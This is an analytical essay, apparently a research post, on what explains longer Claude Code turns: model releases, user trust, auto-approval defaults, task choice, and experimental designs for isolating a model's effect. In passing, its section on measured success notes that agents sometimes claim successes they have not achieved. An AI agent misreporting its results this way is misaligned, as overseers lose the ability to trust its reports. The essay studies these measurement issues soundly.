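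The method fails for work that nobody gave the agent in October. Suppose 2% of January's turns convert whole projects to another programming language, and 10% of those turns exceed 25 minutes. Those long conversions account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% of January's turns that exceed 25 minutes. But conversions made up none of October's turns, so they get a weight of zero and drop out of the calculation.

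Whether these jobs should drop out depends on why nobody gave them to the agent in October. Removing them is right if the idea hadn't occurred to anyone. But if people had tried in September and given up because the model kept failing, removing them deletes the improvement the analyst was looking for. The turn records look the same in both cases, so an analyst should report, alongside the reweighted figure, how much of January's tail is work with no October counterpart.

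### Evidence that people handed over larger jobs

The most dramatic evidence is the growth in the share of individual Codex users who make very large requests. Johnston and colleagues had a model read requests from 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

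Part of this growth could come from people making more requests of every size, but comparing the two thresholds roughly corrects for that. If all users make requests at the same average rate and large ones arrive at random, the average user went from 0.44 hour-long requests a month to 1.21, and from 0.021 eight-hour requests to 0.30. Eight-hour requests therefore grew from about 5% of the hour-long ones to about 24%, whereas more requests of the same kind would have left that percentage unchanged. The increase is smaller, from about 3% to 8%, if a few users make most of the requests (a gamma distribution with shape 0.5).

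So individual Codex users probably began asking for larger jobs. The figures measure only what people asked for, not whether the agent succeeded. Johnston and colleagues also note that the models improved and people gained experience over the same months.

The shift was much smaller among users of the code editor Cursor. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) summarises a study of developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, in which the number of high-complexity messages grew by 68% and low-complexity ones by 22%. If large builds and quick edits in the invented example had grown at those rates, large builds would have risen from 2.5% to 3.4% of turns, and the 99.9th percentile from 25 to about 27 minutes.

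A change in the work could thus explain most of the Claude Code rise or very little of it, depending on whether Claude Code's users are more like those in the Codex sample or those in the Cursor sample. The Codex sample covers personal accounts in a fast-growing population, and the Cursor sample covers companies. Claude Code has both kinds of user.

Some of the larger jobs may be work that nobody would have done without an agent. METR calls this task substitution in its February 2026 analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. In a check on one person's work, 3.5 of eight pull requests were things that person would not have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. METR nicknames low-value but time-consuming jobs of this sort "Cadillac tasks". In a survey by Anthropic (2025), its engineers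 and researchers similarly estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened, including nice-to-have dashboards and exploratory work that was not worth doing manually.

People can take on more optional work for reasons that have little to do with the model. A free week or a higher usage limit may be enough, which makes Anthropic's holiday explanation plausible.

METR also warns about selection, because people mostly use AI on tasks where they expect it to succeed. The transcripts leave out the tasks they keep for themselves, so which tasks are recorded depends partly on what people believe the agent can do. If users underestimated Claude Code in October and judged it more accurately by January, the recorded tasks would have become harder even if the model had not changed.

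### Approvals and interruptions

The clearest published signs of users' trust in Claude Code come from Anthropic's February study, which shows how behavior varies with experience. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% by the time users have completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Part of both increases may be due to selection, since experienced users may have differed from new users to begin with.

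Even if the whole increase in automatic approval came from growing trust, it could explain only part of the longer tail. Suppose a fixed percentage of turns exceeds 25 minutes in automatically approved sessions, and a lower fixed percentage does in the rest. Raising the share of automatically approved sessions from 20% to 40% can at most double the overall share of long turns, and only if manually approved sessions never contain one. With a tail index of 1.85, a doubling moves the 99.9th percentile from 25 minutes to 36. Even that would require the entire user base to go from beginners to veterans of 750 sessions, at a time when many beginners were joining. To reach 45 minutes, users would also have had to assign longer jobs after turning on automatic approval.

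As users come to trust an agent and switch to automatic approval, the longest turns can get longer or shorter, depending on how the product counts a request for permission. For example, a job might have 45 minutes of work and eight evenly spaced permission prompts, each of which the user answers after three minutes. If a prompt ends the turn, manual approval splits the job into nine turns of five minutes, and automatic approval makes it a single turn of 45. If the turn continues and the clock keeps running during the prompts, the turn lasts 69 minutes with manual approval and 45 with automatic approval.

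Experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks this is because they have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. It adds in a footnote that they may also be attempting harder tasks. Longer turns alone could have the same result, because they give users more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long on average, an unchanged chance of interruption per minute would raise the rate per turn from 5% to about 9%.

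Trust and the choice of task are hard to separate, even in a single dataset. On Anthropic's API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom anyway. A long turn on a complex task could therefore reflect the task, the user's trust, or both.

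### What users learn

Users' growing skill can lengthen turns because better instructions give the agent fewer reasons to stop. Some of this is visible in the use of Codex "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for recurring tasks, sometimes with scripts attached. If a developer writes a skill that explains how the team tests and documents its code, the agent no longer has to ask, and a job that used to take three turns may take one. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June.

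This fivefold growth reflects more than users' learning. Some skills, such as image generation, are preinstalled, and others come with plugins that users only have to install. Custom skills, which users or their organisations write, are better evidence of learning. Plugins and custom skills accounted for most of the growth, so both the users and the product probably contributed. Skill use was far more common inside OpenAI, at 96.2% of Codex users, than among organisational customers (30.4%) or individuals (25.7%).

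The user's knowledge of the subject matters too. Anthropic's June study rates expertise for the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. Anthropic calls a session a verified success if the model judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Verified successes made up 15% of sessions rated novice and 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or above. These rates compare sessions that match on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and the user's broad type of occupation.

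The difference was larger in sessions that ran into trouble. Of these, 4% of those rated novice still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of those rated expert. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Long jobs have more opportunities to run into trouble, so a user who can steer the agent out of it will probably complete more of them, whichever model is running.

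The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, which is a weakness. The classifier takes it as a sign of expertise when the user corrects Claude more than Claude corrects the user, and a smooth session may make anyone look competent. A gap between novices and experts also doesn't show that users became more expert between October and January, which the skill explanation of the rise requires.

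METR's transcripts suggest how much the speedup from an agent can depend on the person using it. Seven colleagues used Claude Code in the same month, and METR estimated that it sped up the tasks they gave it by factors of about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once on active days, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. The estimates are rough, since they came from a model that was typically within a factor of two or three of human judgements, and the seven people did different work. But such a wide range is hard to attribute to the model behind Claude Code.

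### Defaults and other product changes

Claude Code originally required approval for each action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing the setting to suit preferences they already had. For example, a developer who wanted automatic approval from the start but took 100 sessions to turn it on would not have become more trusting.

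The company has since changed that default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, so Claude rarely has to wait for the user. Anthropic expects this to let Claude work for longer stretches. The series of turn durations will therefore probably show a break at that date, even if the model's capability doesn't change.

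We would also learn little about users' trust from the break. Before the change, users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypasses them. Users who approved almost every prompt now see far fewer of them.

Because Enterprise customers initially kept the old default, an analyst can estimate the effect of the new one by comparing how the tail changed on Team and Enterprise plans over the same weeks. The Team figures should include all users, even those who switched back. Comparing people who chose auto mode with people who did not would be less reliable. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests than others, but the more productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

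Product changes can also affect how well the agent works. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking had made the interface appear frozen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists this as the first of three unrelated changes behind the complaints, none of which altered the model's weights. Less thinking shortens a turn, but it may also lead to more mistakes and more attempts. A comparison of February with late March at default settings would cover the same model at two levels of effort, so any claim about capability has to state the effort setting.

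Some changes arrive together with a new model. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking" in early February, which lets the model decide how much to reason about a task instead of using a fixed budget (Fortune, 2026). A comparison of turn durations before and after that release therefore measures the combined effect of the new model and adaptive thinking.

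All these dated changes came after January 2026, so none of them explains the autumn rise. But Anthropic says the product was also improving daily during the rise. To account for such changes, a company needs to record the software version, permission mode and effort setting for every turn, and whether the user chose each setting or received it by default.

### Trust and harder tasks as effects of the model

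With all these records, an analyst can compare October and January turns that have the same kind of task, the same permission mode and equally skilled users. But if the model was one of the reasons users changed, the analyst would be wrong to attribute any remaining difference to the model. A causal diagram, in which each arrow means one thing influences another, shows why.

```
better model ──────────────────────────► turn duration
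     │                                         ▲
     └────► trust, skill, choice of task ──────┘
                         ▲
practice ────────────────┘
```

A better model can affect turn duration directly, for instance by finishing the same job sooner. It can also affect it indirectly, by leading people to trust the model more and give it harder work. Practice also leads users to do this, even when the model hasn't changed.

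There is some evidence that users' behaviour changes both with practice and as models improve. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews with 53 of its staff, many described starting with simple tasks and gradually delegating more complex ones. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. This sounds like the effect of practice, but many also called the boundary of what they delegate a "moving target" and said they moved it as the models improved.

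Cursor's data are also consistent with better models changing the work people give them. Melas-Kyriazi describes developers who first used better models to do more work of the same complexity, then moved to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. The study suggests that people need time to discover what a new model can do. But developers were also gaining practice during those weeks, so the delay alone doesn't show whether the model or the practice was responsible. The delay does weaken one of Anthropic's arguments, because if a better model lengthens turns mainly by changing what people ask for, the effect would build up over weeks, and a curve that rises smoothly across releases could still be largely due to the models.

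Suppose, using invented numbers, that long turns became three times as common between October and January for three reasons. The new model finished the same jobs faster, which multiplied the number of long turns by 0.8. Users responded to the model with more trust and harder tasks, which multiplied the number by 2.25. Users also gained practice they would have gained without the new model, which multiplied it by 1.67 (0.8 × 2.25 × 1.67 ≈ 3). The new model then reduced the number of long turns by 20% if we count only its speed, but increased it by 80% if we also count how users responded to it (0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8).

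| What the analyst holds constant | Factor | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | How much more common did long turns become? |
| Practice, trust, skill and tasks | 0.8 | Does the new model produce more long turns when the same user gives it the same job? |
| Practice only | 1.8 | How much did the new model add, including through the way users responded to it? |

The first answer credits the new model with what users learned on their own. The second removes the main way the new model lengthened turns, which statisticians call over-control, and makes the model appear to have shortened them. Someone planning how much supervision or computing power long runs will need can use the first answer. A developer choosing between two models for an existing set of jobs needs the second, and anyone claiming that better models caused the trend needs the third.

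Even the factor of 1.8 measures the model's effect on turn duration, not its ability. People might trust a new model with larger jobs because its progress reports sound confident, and the model might then fail at them.

Anthropic's data on user experience show how the choice of controls can change an estimate. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The advantage was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 when the comparison also accounted for the model, country and type of use. If people learn with practice which tasks suit Claude, the 3-point estimate leaves out part of what they learned. But if early adopters simply had jobs with more suitable tasks, the 5-point estimate includes a difference that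 practice did not cause. The report covers conversations in general, not long coding runs, but an analyst of Claude Code would also have to decide whether to compare users only within the same task.

Holding trust constant can distort the answer in another way, because a new model changes which kinds of people trust the agent. Imagine 100 users with equal numbers of turns. In October, only the 20 boldest use automatic approval, and 1% of their turns exceed 25 minutes. In January, a better model leads 20 cautious users to switch it on too. Only 0.4% of their turns are that long, while the bold users' share stays at 1%. Among everyone with automatic approval, the share of long turns has fallen from 1% to 0.7%. This can happen without anyone's turns becoming shorter, and the cautious users' turns may well have become longer.

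An analyst can avoid much of this by adjusting only for things the new model could not have influenced, such as the user's permission settings, tasks and turn durations in the month before the release. Time since sign-up is also safer than the number of sessions, since people may start more sessions because the model has improved. The comparison then accounts for how users differed beforehand without removing the effects of their response to the new model. The analyst also needs people with similar histories who are using different models at the same time, and the surest way to get them is to assign the models at random.

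## Using model releases and experiments to isolate the model

A new model arrives on a particular day, whereas users' trust, skill and ambition usually grow gradually. Anthropic reasoned that if autonomy depended purely on capability, the longest turns would lengthen sharply at each launch. The 99.9th percentile of turn length instead rose smoothly, which Anthropic took as a sign that factors other than better models also contributed.

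The percentile rose from late September 2025 to early January 2026. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, just as the rise began, then the smaller Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Opus 4.6 followed on 5 February 2026, after the percentile had peaked. Opus 4.5 was therefore the only new flagship released during the rise, so the claim that the rise was smooth across releases rests largely on the shape of the curve around 24 November.

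### Why a better model need not cause a jump

Even to conclude that better models were not the only cause, we must assume that most users switched to each new model soon after its launch and started longer jobs straight away.

Suppose a new model triples the share of turns over 25 minutes, from 0.1% to 0.3%, and users move to it at an even pace over ten weeks. When a fraction *a* of all turns runs on the new model, the overall share is 0.1% × (1 + 2*a*). With a tail index of 1.85, the 99.9th percentile is

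25 × (1 + 2*a*)^(1/1.85) minutes.

This comes to about 36 minutes at half adoption and 45 at full adoption. The largest weekly gain is 2.6 minutes, in the first week. The model causes the entire rise in this invented example, yet the curve has no jump.

Users may also take weeks to give a new model harder work, as Cursor's users did. If each user's share of long turns rises evenly over the six weeks after switching, the climb takes 16 weeks. The table compares both cases with a third, in which everyone switches on launch day, the effect is immediate, and the chart shows a seven-day average.

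| Weeks since release | Everyone switches at once | Switching spread over ten weeks | Switching over ten weeks, then six weeks of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 1 | 45 min | 28 min | 25 min |
| 2 | 45 min | 30 min | 26 min |
| 5 | 45 min | 36 min | 30 min |
| 8 | 45 min | 42 min | 36 min |
| 10 | 45 min | 45 min | 40 min |
| 13 | 45 min | 45 min | 44 min |
| 16 | 45 min | 45 min | 45 min |

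Anthropic's curve climbed about 20 minutes in roughly 14 weeks, or 1.4 minutes a week. Even after averaging, a sudden gain of 3 minutes at the release of Opus 4.5 would have tripled the slope for a week. Averaging could therefore hide only a smaller jump, but even a large effect could be completely hidden if users were slow to switch to the new model and learn to use it. Sixteen weeks from the release of Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September ends in mid-January, so that model alone could in principle have produced a climb as long as the one in the chart.

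Some developers switch to a new model almost at once, and others don't switch at all. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) identified the models used for public GitHub pull requests from a line that Claude Code adds. Claude Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before a US government directive suspended it. In those three days, 297 developers used it, and the line named it in 82% of the pull requests they wrote with Claude. Another 8,908 developers used Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July but had no pull requests naming Fable 5, although it became available again on 1 July.

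Improvements don't always come in large steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. A product updated this way could become steadily more capable without any jump. Claude models have separate release dates, so this objection applies less to them.

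Anthropic also took the smooth curve as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That conclusion follows if turns grew longer while people kept using the same model, but not if people were gradually moving to a better one. Anthropic's chart pools the models, so it can't distinguish these cases, but a separate curve for each model would help. In the example without learning, the percentile stays at 25 minutes for the old model and 45 for the new one, and only their shares of use change. If growing trust caused the rise, the percentile would increase within each model.

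### Jellyfish's trend by model

Jellyfish Research's chart for spring 2026 has a separate line for each model. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 held steady at about 70 to 100 minutes, while the one for Opus 4.7 started low and peaked above 150 minutes before settling near 90. Jellyfish Research concludes that new models are increasing the time agents can run. But 90 minutes is within the range for Opus 4.6, so the chart shows no lasting difference between the two models.

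The caption also has the Opus 4.7 line starting in mid-March, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* both give the release date as 16 April. Early access might explain this. Christie's *Claude Code EAP Report* (2026) has data on Opus 4.6 from 3 February, two days before its public release, through an early access programme. A month of early access at Jellyfish's client companies would be much longer than that, and the turns would probably come from a few testers. If the caption should have read mid-April, the low start, the peak and the settled value all fall within about two weeks, which is too short to establish a stable level.

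People who try a model in its first days are unlikely to be typical users. Suppose 0.25% of enthusiasts' turns last more than 90 minutes, compared with 0.05% of everyone else's, whichever model they use. If enthusiasts start a quarter of all turns, the 99.9th percentile of turn length is 90 minutes. If only enthusiasts use a new model just after its release, its 99.9th percentile starts at about 148 minutes and falls back to 90 as other people switch. These invented numbers reproduce the peak and decline in Jellyfish's chart even though the old and new models perform identically.

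They also imply that the old model's percentile should drop to about 62 minutes once the enthusiasts leave. But Jellyfish Research reports a steady line for Opus 4.6, the old model, so either the enthusiasts kept using both models or the enthusiasts don't explain the whole peak.

Novelty could produce a similar peak even among the same users, because someone curious about a new model may give it an unusually large job in the first week and then return to normal work. Jellyfish Research suggests that users explore a new model and gain trust in it until long runs become consistent. Exploration would explain why the percentile rises and then falls, but growing trust alone would not explain the fall.

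Chance also matters more in the first days after a release, when few turns run on the new model. On a day with 1,000 such turns, only one lies beyond the 99.9th percentile, so one or two agents waiting for a slow build could change that percentile considerably.

Claude Code also had different default reasoning efforts for the two models. By late April, according to Anthropic, the default was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for all other models. For the first four days after Opus 4.7's release, Claude Code also instructed models to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

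Anthropic also changed its advice to users. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by thezvi, lists Anthropic's recommendations for using the new model in Claude Code, which include specifying the task in the first turn, requiring fewer user interactions and using auto mode where appropriate. Following this advice would probably lengthen turns on any model, so even a clear jump on 16 April would not have shown that greater capability caused it.

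### Following the same users through a switch

Comparing the same people before and after they switch models rules out lasting differences between early adopters and everyone else as an explanation. Christie made this comparison for one user across 2,837 Claude Code tasks. The median task took 42 seconds with Opus 4.5 and 62 seconds with Opus 4.6. Christie attributes part of the increase to the user giving the newer model larger tasks. The Opus 4.6 tasks all fell within 13 days, so a particular project or the novelty of the model could have affected all of them.

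Comparing tasks of equal complexity would not remove this problem, because Christie infers complexity from the number of tool calls, files touched and lines changed. Opus 4.6 made 44% more tool calls per task, so the same job could count as more complex when Opus 4.6 did it. The study also has too few tasks to measure the extreme tail. With 937 tasks on Opus 4.6, fewer than one would be expected beyond the 99.9th percentile.

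A comparison group helps remove the effects of the date. Suppose turns longer than 25 minutes become three times as common among people who switch to a new model, and twice as common over the same weeks among people who keep the old one. The date accounts for a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 1.5 is the estimated effect of switching. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same factor if nobody had switched.

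The assumption fails if people switch because they are about to start a large project. Hua followed 1,208 developers through five model upgrades in 2026 and compared the week before each release with the week after. The share of pull requests they opened in their own repositories rose from 64% to 75%, so their work changed at about the same time as the model.

The suspension of Fable 5 avoids this difficulty because users did not choose when to lose the model. Hua compared the 297 Fable 5 users with the 8,908 developers on Opus 4.8 before, during and after the 19-day suspension. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Over 90% were merged within seven days anyway, which left little room for improvement.

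Hua did not measure turn duration, but Anthropic could use the same design to study it. Users' trust and skill would not suddenly drop on the evening of 12 June, so if long turns became rarer as soon as the model went away and more common when it came back, the likely cause would be the model or something that changed with it, such as speed or usage limits.

This natural experiment has its own weaknesses. Users had only three days to get used to Fable 5 before losing it, and after it returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it. Averaged over the two periods of availability, Fable 5's share of pull requests was about 54 percentage points higher than during the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.6 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, close to Hua's own estimate of 2.7. As a check, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension. Nobody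 had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should be zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, which is compatible with zero, but the data are too noisy to detect small effects.

### Releasing a model in stages

A company can also give a new model to different groups of users on different dates. Analysts can compare people who have the model with people still waiting in the same week, so that holidays and general product updates affect both groups. The comparison works best if the company chooses the order at random. If the most eager customers go first, the comparison has the same early-adopter problem as Jellyfish's chart.

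The comparison group must still be waiting for the model. Suppose group A gets the model in week 0 and group B in week 4. Between weeks 4 and 8, group A's share of long turns rises from 0.2% to 0.3% because its users are still learning, while group B's rises from 0.1% to 0.2% because it now has the model. Subtracting group A's increase from group B's gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the model doubled group B's share. Comparing group B with a third group that was still waiting would have shown the effect, but that comparison is impossible once everyone has the model.

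Published rollouts often lack a comparison group that keeps using the old model. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta tried successive models that fix code in response to reviewers' comments. During February 2025, Meta rolled out the largest of its own models to all code reviews. Its measure of how often engineers applied the fixes was 9.22 percentage points higher than with GPT-4o. Because every review used the new model, other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the difference.

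People also adopt tools at different times without a planned rollout. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used a matched event study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Such a study lines people up by the date they adopted a tool and compares them with similar people who had not. Commits rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The tools differed as well as the models, so the study cannot isolate the model's effect. Matching also removes only the differences between people that the researchers recorded.

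### Assigning the model at random

Random assignment removes systematic differences between the groups, including unrecorded ones. In September 2025, Google used it to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version trained further on Google's own engineering data. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 29,000 users over seven working days, almost all of whom used the models inside a coding agent. Users did not know which model they had.

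The customised model's accepted code was 16.8% more likely to survive into final submissions. Its average turn was 8.85% shorter, and it needed 23% fewer iterations per turn. Anyone who took longer turns as a sign of greater ability would have picked the wrong model. This is the best available evidence that improving a model can shorten its turns in real use. However, the result is for the mean turn, and the longest turns may have changed differently.

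Cursor's test of an updated Composer 1.5 had a similar result. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency by 10.3%. They give no sample size or margin of error, and latency may not be the length of a whole turn.

Random assignment isolates the model's effect only if the rest of the product is the same for both groups. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) randomly assigns users to either a new model with its own client configuration or the existing model with the existing configuration. This is a sensible way to decide what to ship, but it measures the combined effect of the model and the configuration.

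Holding the product fixed is hard because Anthropic spends weeks before each release tuning Claude Code to the new model. Software tuned for one model may put the other at a disadvantage. A company could use four groups to test both models on both versions of the software, then measure the effects of the model and the software separately and see whether one depends on the other.

### Estimating an effect at the 99.9th percentile

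The average can move in the opposite direction from the tail. Suppose that in 1,000 turns with the old model, 998 average 2 minutes and two last 25 minutes. With the new model, the 998 average 1.8 minutes and the two last 45. The mean falls by 8%, but the 99.9th percentile rises from 25 to 45 minutes. An experiment on the tail therefore has to compare the 99.9th percentiles of the two groups. This comparison shows how the distributions differ, but it doesn't show the effect on any individual user, because different people may supply the longest turns in each group.

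Such an experiment needs many users. With a tail index of 1.85 and the twentyfold loss from clustering assumed earlier, each group needs about 265,000 turns for an 80% chance of detecting an 80% rise at the 5% significance level, and about 10 million turns for the same chance of detecting a 10% rise. At 200 turns per user per week, a one-week experiment needs about 1,300 users in each group to detect the larger rise and 50,000 to detect the smaller one. The margin of error should come from resampling users, as in the tests of JetBrains-style code completion in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026).

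*Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2021) extrapolates from less extreme percentiles when a sample is too small to contain enough extreme turns. If both groups have a 99th percentile of 12 minutes, but the tail index is 2.5 with the old model and 1.85 with the new one, the extrapolated 99.9th percentiles are 12 × 10^(1/2.5) ≈ 30 minutes and 12 × 10^(1/1.85) ≈ 42 minutes. This difference comes entirely from the tail indices, so it is very sensitive to errors in estimating them.

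Simple estimates of the tail index also change if you add a constant to every duration. Jellyfish Research adds one minute to each turn when it calculates wall-clock minutes, so that choice could affect the extrapolation. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) removes this dependence by using differences between percentiles to extrapolate, instead of multiplying.

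A new model can also change how many turns people start. Suppose a user starts 200 turns a week, two of them long. With a better model, quick edits need fewer corrections, so the user starts only 100 turns, still with two long ones. The share of long turns doubles even though their number stays the same, so an experiment should also report the number of long turns per user per week.

### Blinding and the length of the experiment

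People who know they have the newest model may give it bigger jobs because of its name. Hiding which model they have prevents this but still lets them respond to how well it works. Jahani, Manning and colleagues demonstrated such a response with image models in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. DALL-E 3 users produced closer copies.

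The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This gave 51% of the improvement, so the other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. They adapted within a session of at most 25 minutes, without knowing which model they were using.

A company could similarly replay October's coding requests on January's model, starting from the same files, to measure the model's direct effect on turn duration. This is harder with a coding agent because each turn may depend on earlier ones, while the image models treated every prompt separately. A replay also has no user to answer questions or lose patience, so it can measure how long the agent keeps going alone but not how long people would let it run.

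Blinding is difficult to maintain when one model is noticeably better. In Google's experiment, users of the baseline model complained of a drop in quality, and some tried to regain access to the customised one. Kini and colleagues do not say how many succeeded. Analysts should keep users who regained access in their assigned group, even though this makes the measured effect smaller, because moving them would undo the randomisation. The complaints also suggest that some users were already used to the customised model, and that the experiment therefore partly measured the effect of taking it away.

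Seven working days are too few to measure slow growth in trust. If a new model eventually triples the share of long turns, but the effect builds evenly over six weeks, a one-week experiment captures only a twelfth of the increase on average. The 99.9th percentile would be about 27 minutes instead of the eventual 45. Novelty could bias the result upward if people test the model with unusually large jobs at first. Running the experiment for two or three months and reporting the effect for each week would help distinguish growing trust from fading novelty. But users at Google were trying to leave the control group within days, and keeping people on an older model for months would be harder.

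## Comparing the trend with measured success

Even a perfectly run experiment on turn duration shows only whether a new model makes turns longer. In a long turn, the agent may have succeeded, failed slowly, waited or got stuck in a loop, so a claim about capability also needs a success rate on tasks of a stated difficulty.

Suppose three models each attempt the same 100 jobs, all of which would take a skilled programmer four hours. The numbers are invented.

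| Model | Jobs completed | Length of successful runs | Length of failed runs | Runs over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 25 min | 10 min | 0 |
| New model A | 30 | 25 min | 60 min | 70 |
| New model B | 60 | 20 min | 10 min | 0 |

Model A has by far the longest runs, but only because it takes longer to fail. Model B completes twice as many jobs as either of the others and never runs for more than 20 minutes.

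A success rate can also mislead if the difficulty of the jobs isn't stated. If an agent completes 90% of small jobs and 30% of large ones, and large jobs grow from 10% to 40% of its work, its overall success rate falls from 84% to 66% even though the agent is as capable as before.

### Success on Anthropic's hardest internal tasks

Anthropic's February study includes some data on success, though only for the company's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic had Claude decide whether each session's task had succeeded and rate its complexity on four levels, the highest of which makes up the "most challenging" group.

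The rise in measured success is better evidence of growing capability than the rise in turn duration, because it reflects completed work at a roughly constant level of difficulty. The fall in interventions also makes it less likely that staff got better results by helping more. But interventions are averaged over all sessions, so staff may have helped less with easy jobs and just as much with hard ones. Splitting the same work into shorter sessions would also lower the average.

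The post gives the factor of increase but not the success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but after the first, the agent still fails at four out of five hard tasks.

Relying on Claude as the judge is another weakness, because agents sometimes claim successes they haven't achieved, and Claude may accept these claims when it reads the transcript. Suppose the true success rate stayed at 20% and Claude recognised every real success. For the measured rate to double from 24% to 48%, the share of failures that Claude counted as successes would have to rise from 5% to 35%. Errors that large seem unlikely, though smaller ones could have inflated the factor. Claude could also err in the other direction. If a better model makes a hard job look simple, Claude may assign the session to a lower level, which removes a success from the top level.

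Anthropic's employees know the model unusually well, and they gained practice over those months. The figures therefore reflect both the model and its users' skill, and customers may have seen a smaller improvement.

### What METR's time horizon measures

A controlled test removes most of the user's influence. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* increases:

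P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one-half when *t* equals *h*. The number *b* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × 4^(−1/b). If *h* is five hours and *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is an hour and a quarter.

To compare Claude Code's 42 minutes of running time with METR's nearly five hours of human time for Claude Opus 4.5, we would need to know how fast the agent works compared with a person. If it works three times as fast, 42 minutes cover about two hours of human work. At seven times the speed they cover about five hours, and at 15 times about ten and a half. A 42-minute turn could be well within the model's horizon or far beyond it, and it may also have failed.

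### How much the usage tail adds

Controlled measurements were also rising in these months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original plot, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in 14 weeks, roughly the period in which Claude Code's 99.9th percentile grew by a factor of 1.8. The two factors need not match, because a model with a longer horizon may also work faster, in which case turns need not lengthen at all.

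METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. Both trends cover much longer periods than the autumn of 2025, but they make it very likely that Claude models were improving then.

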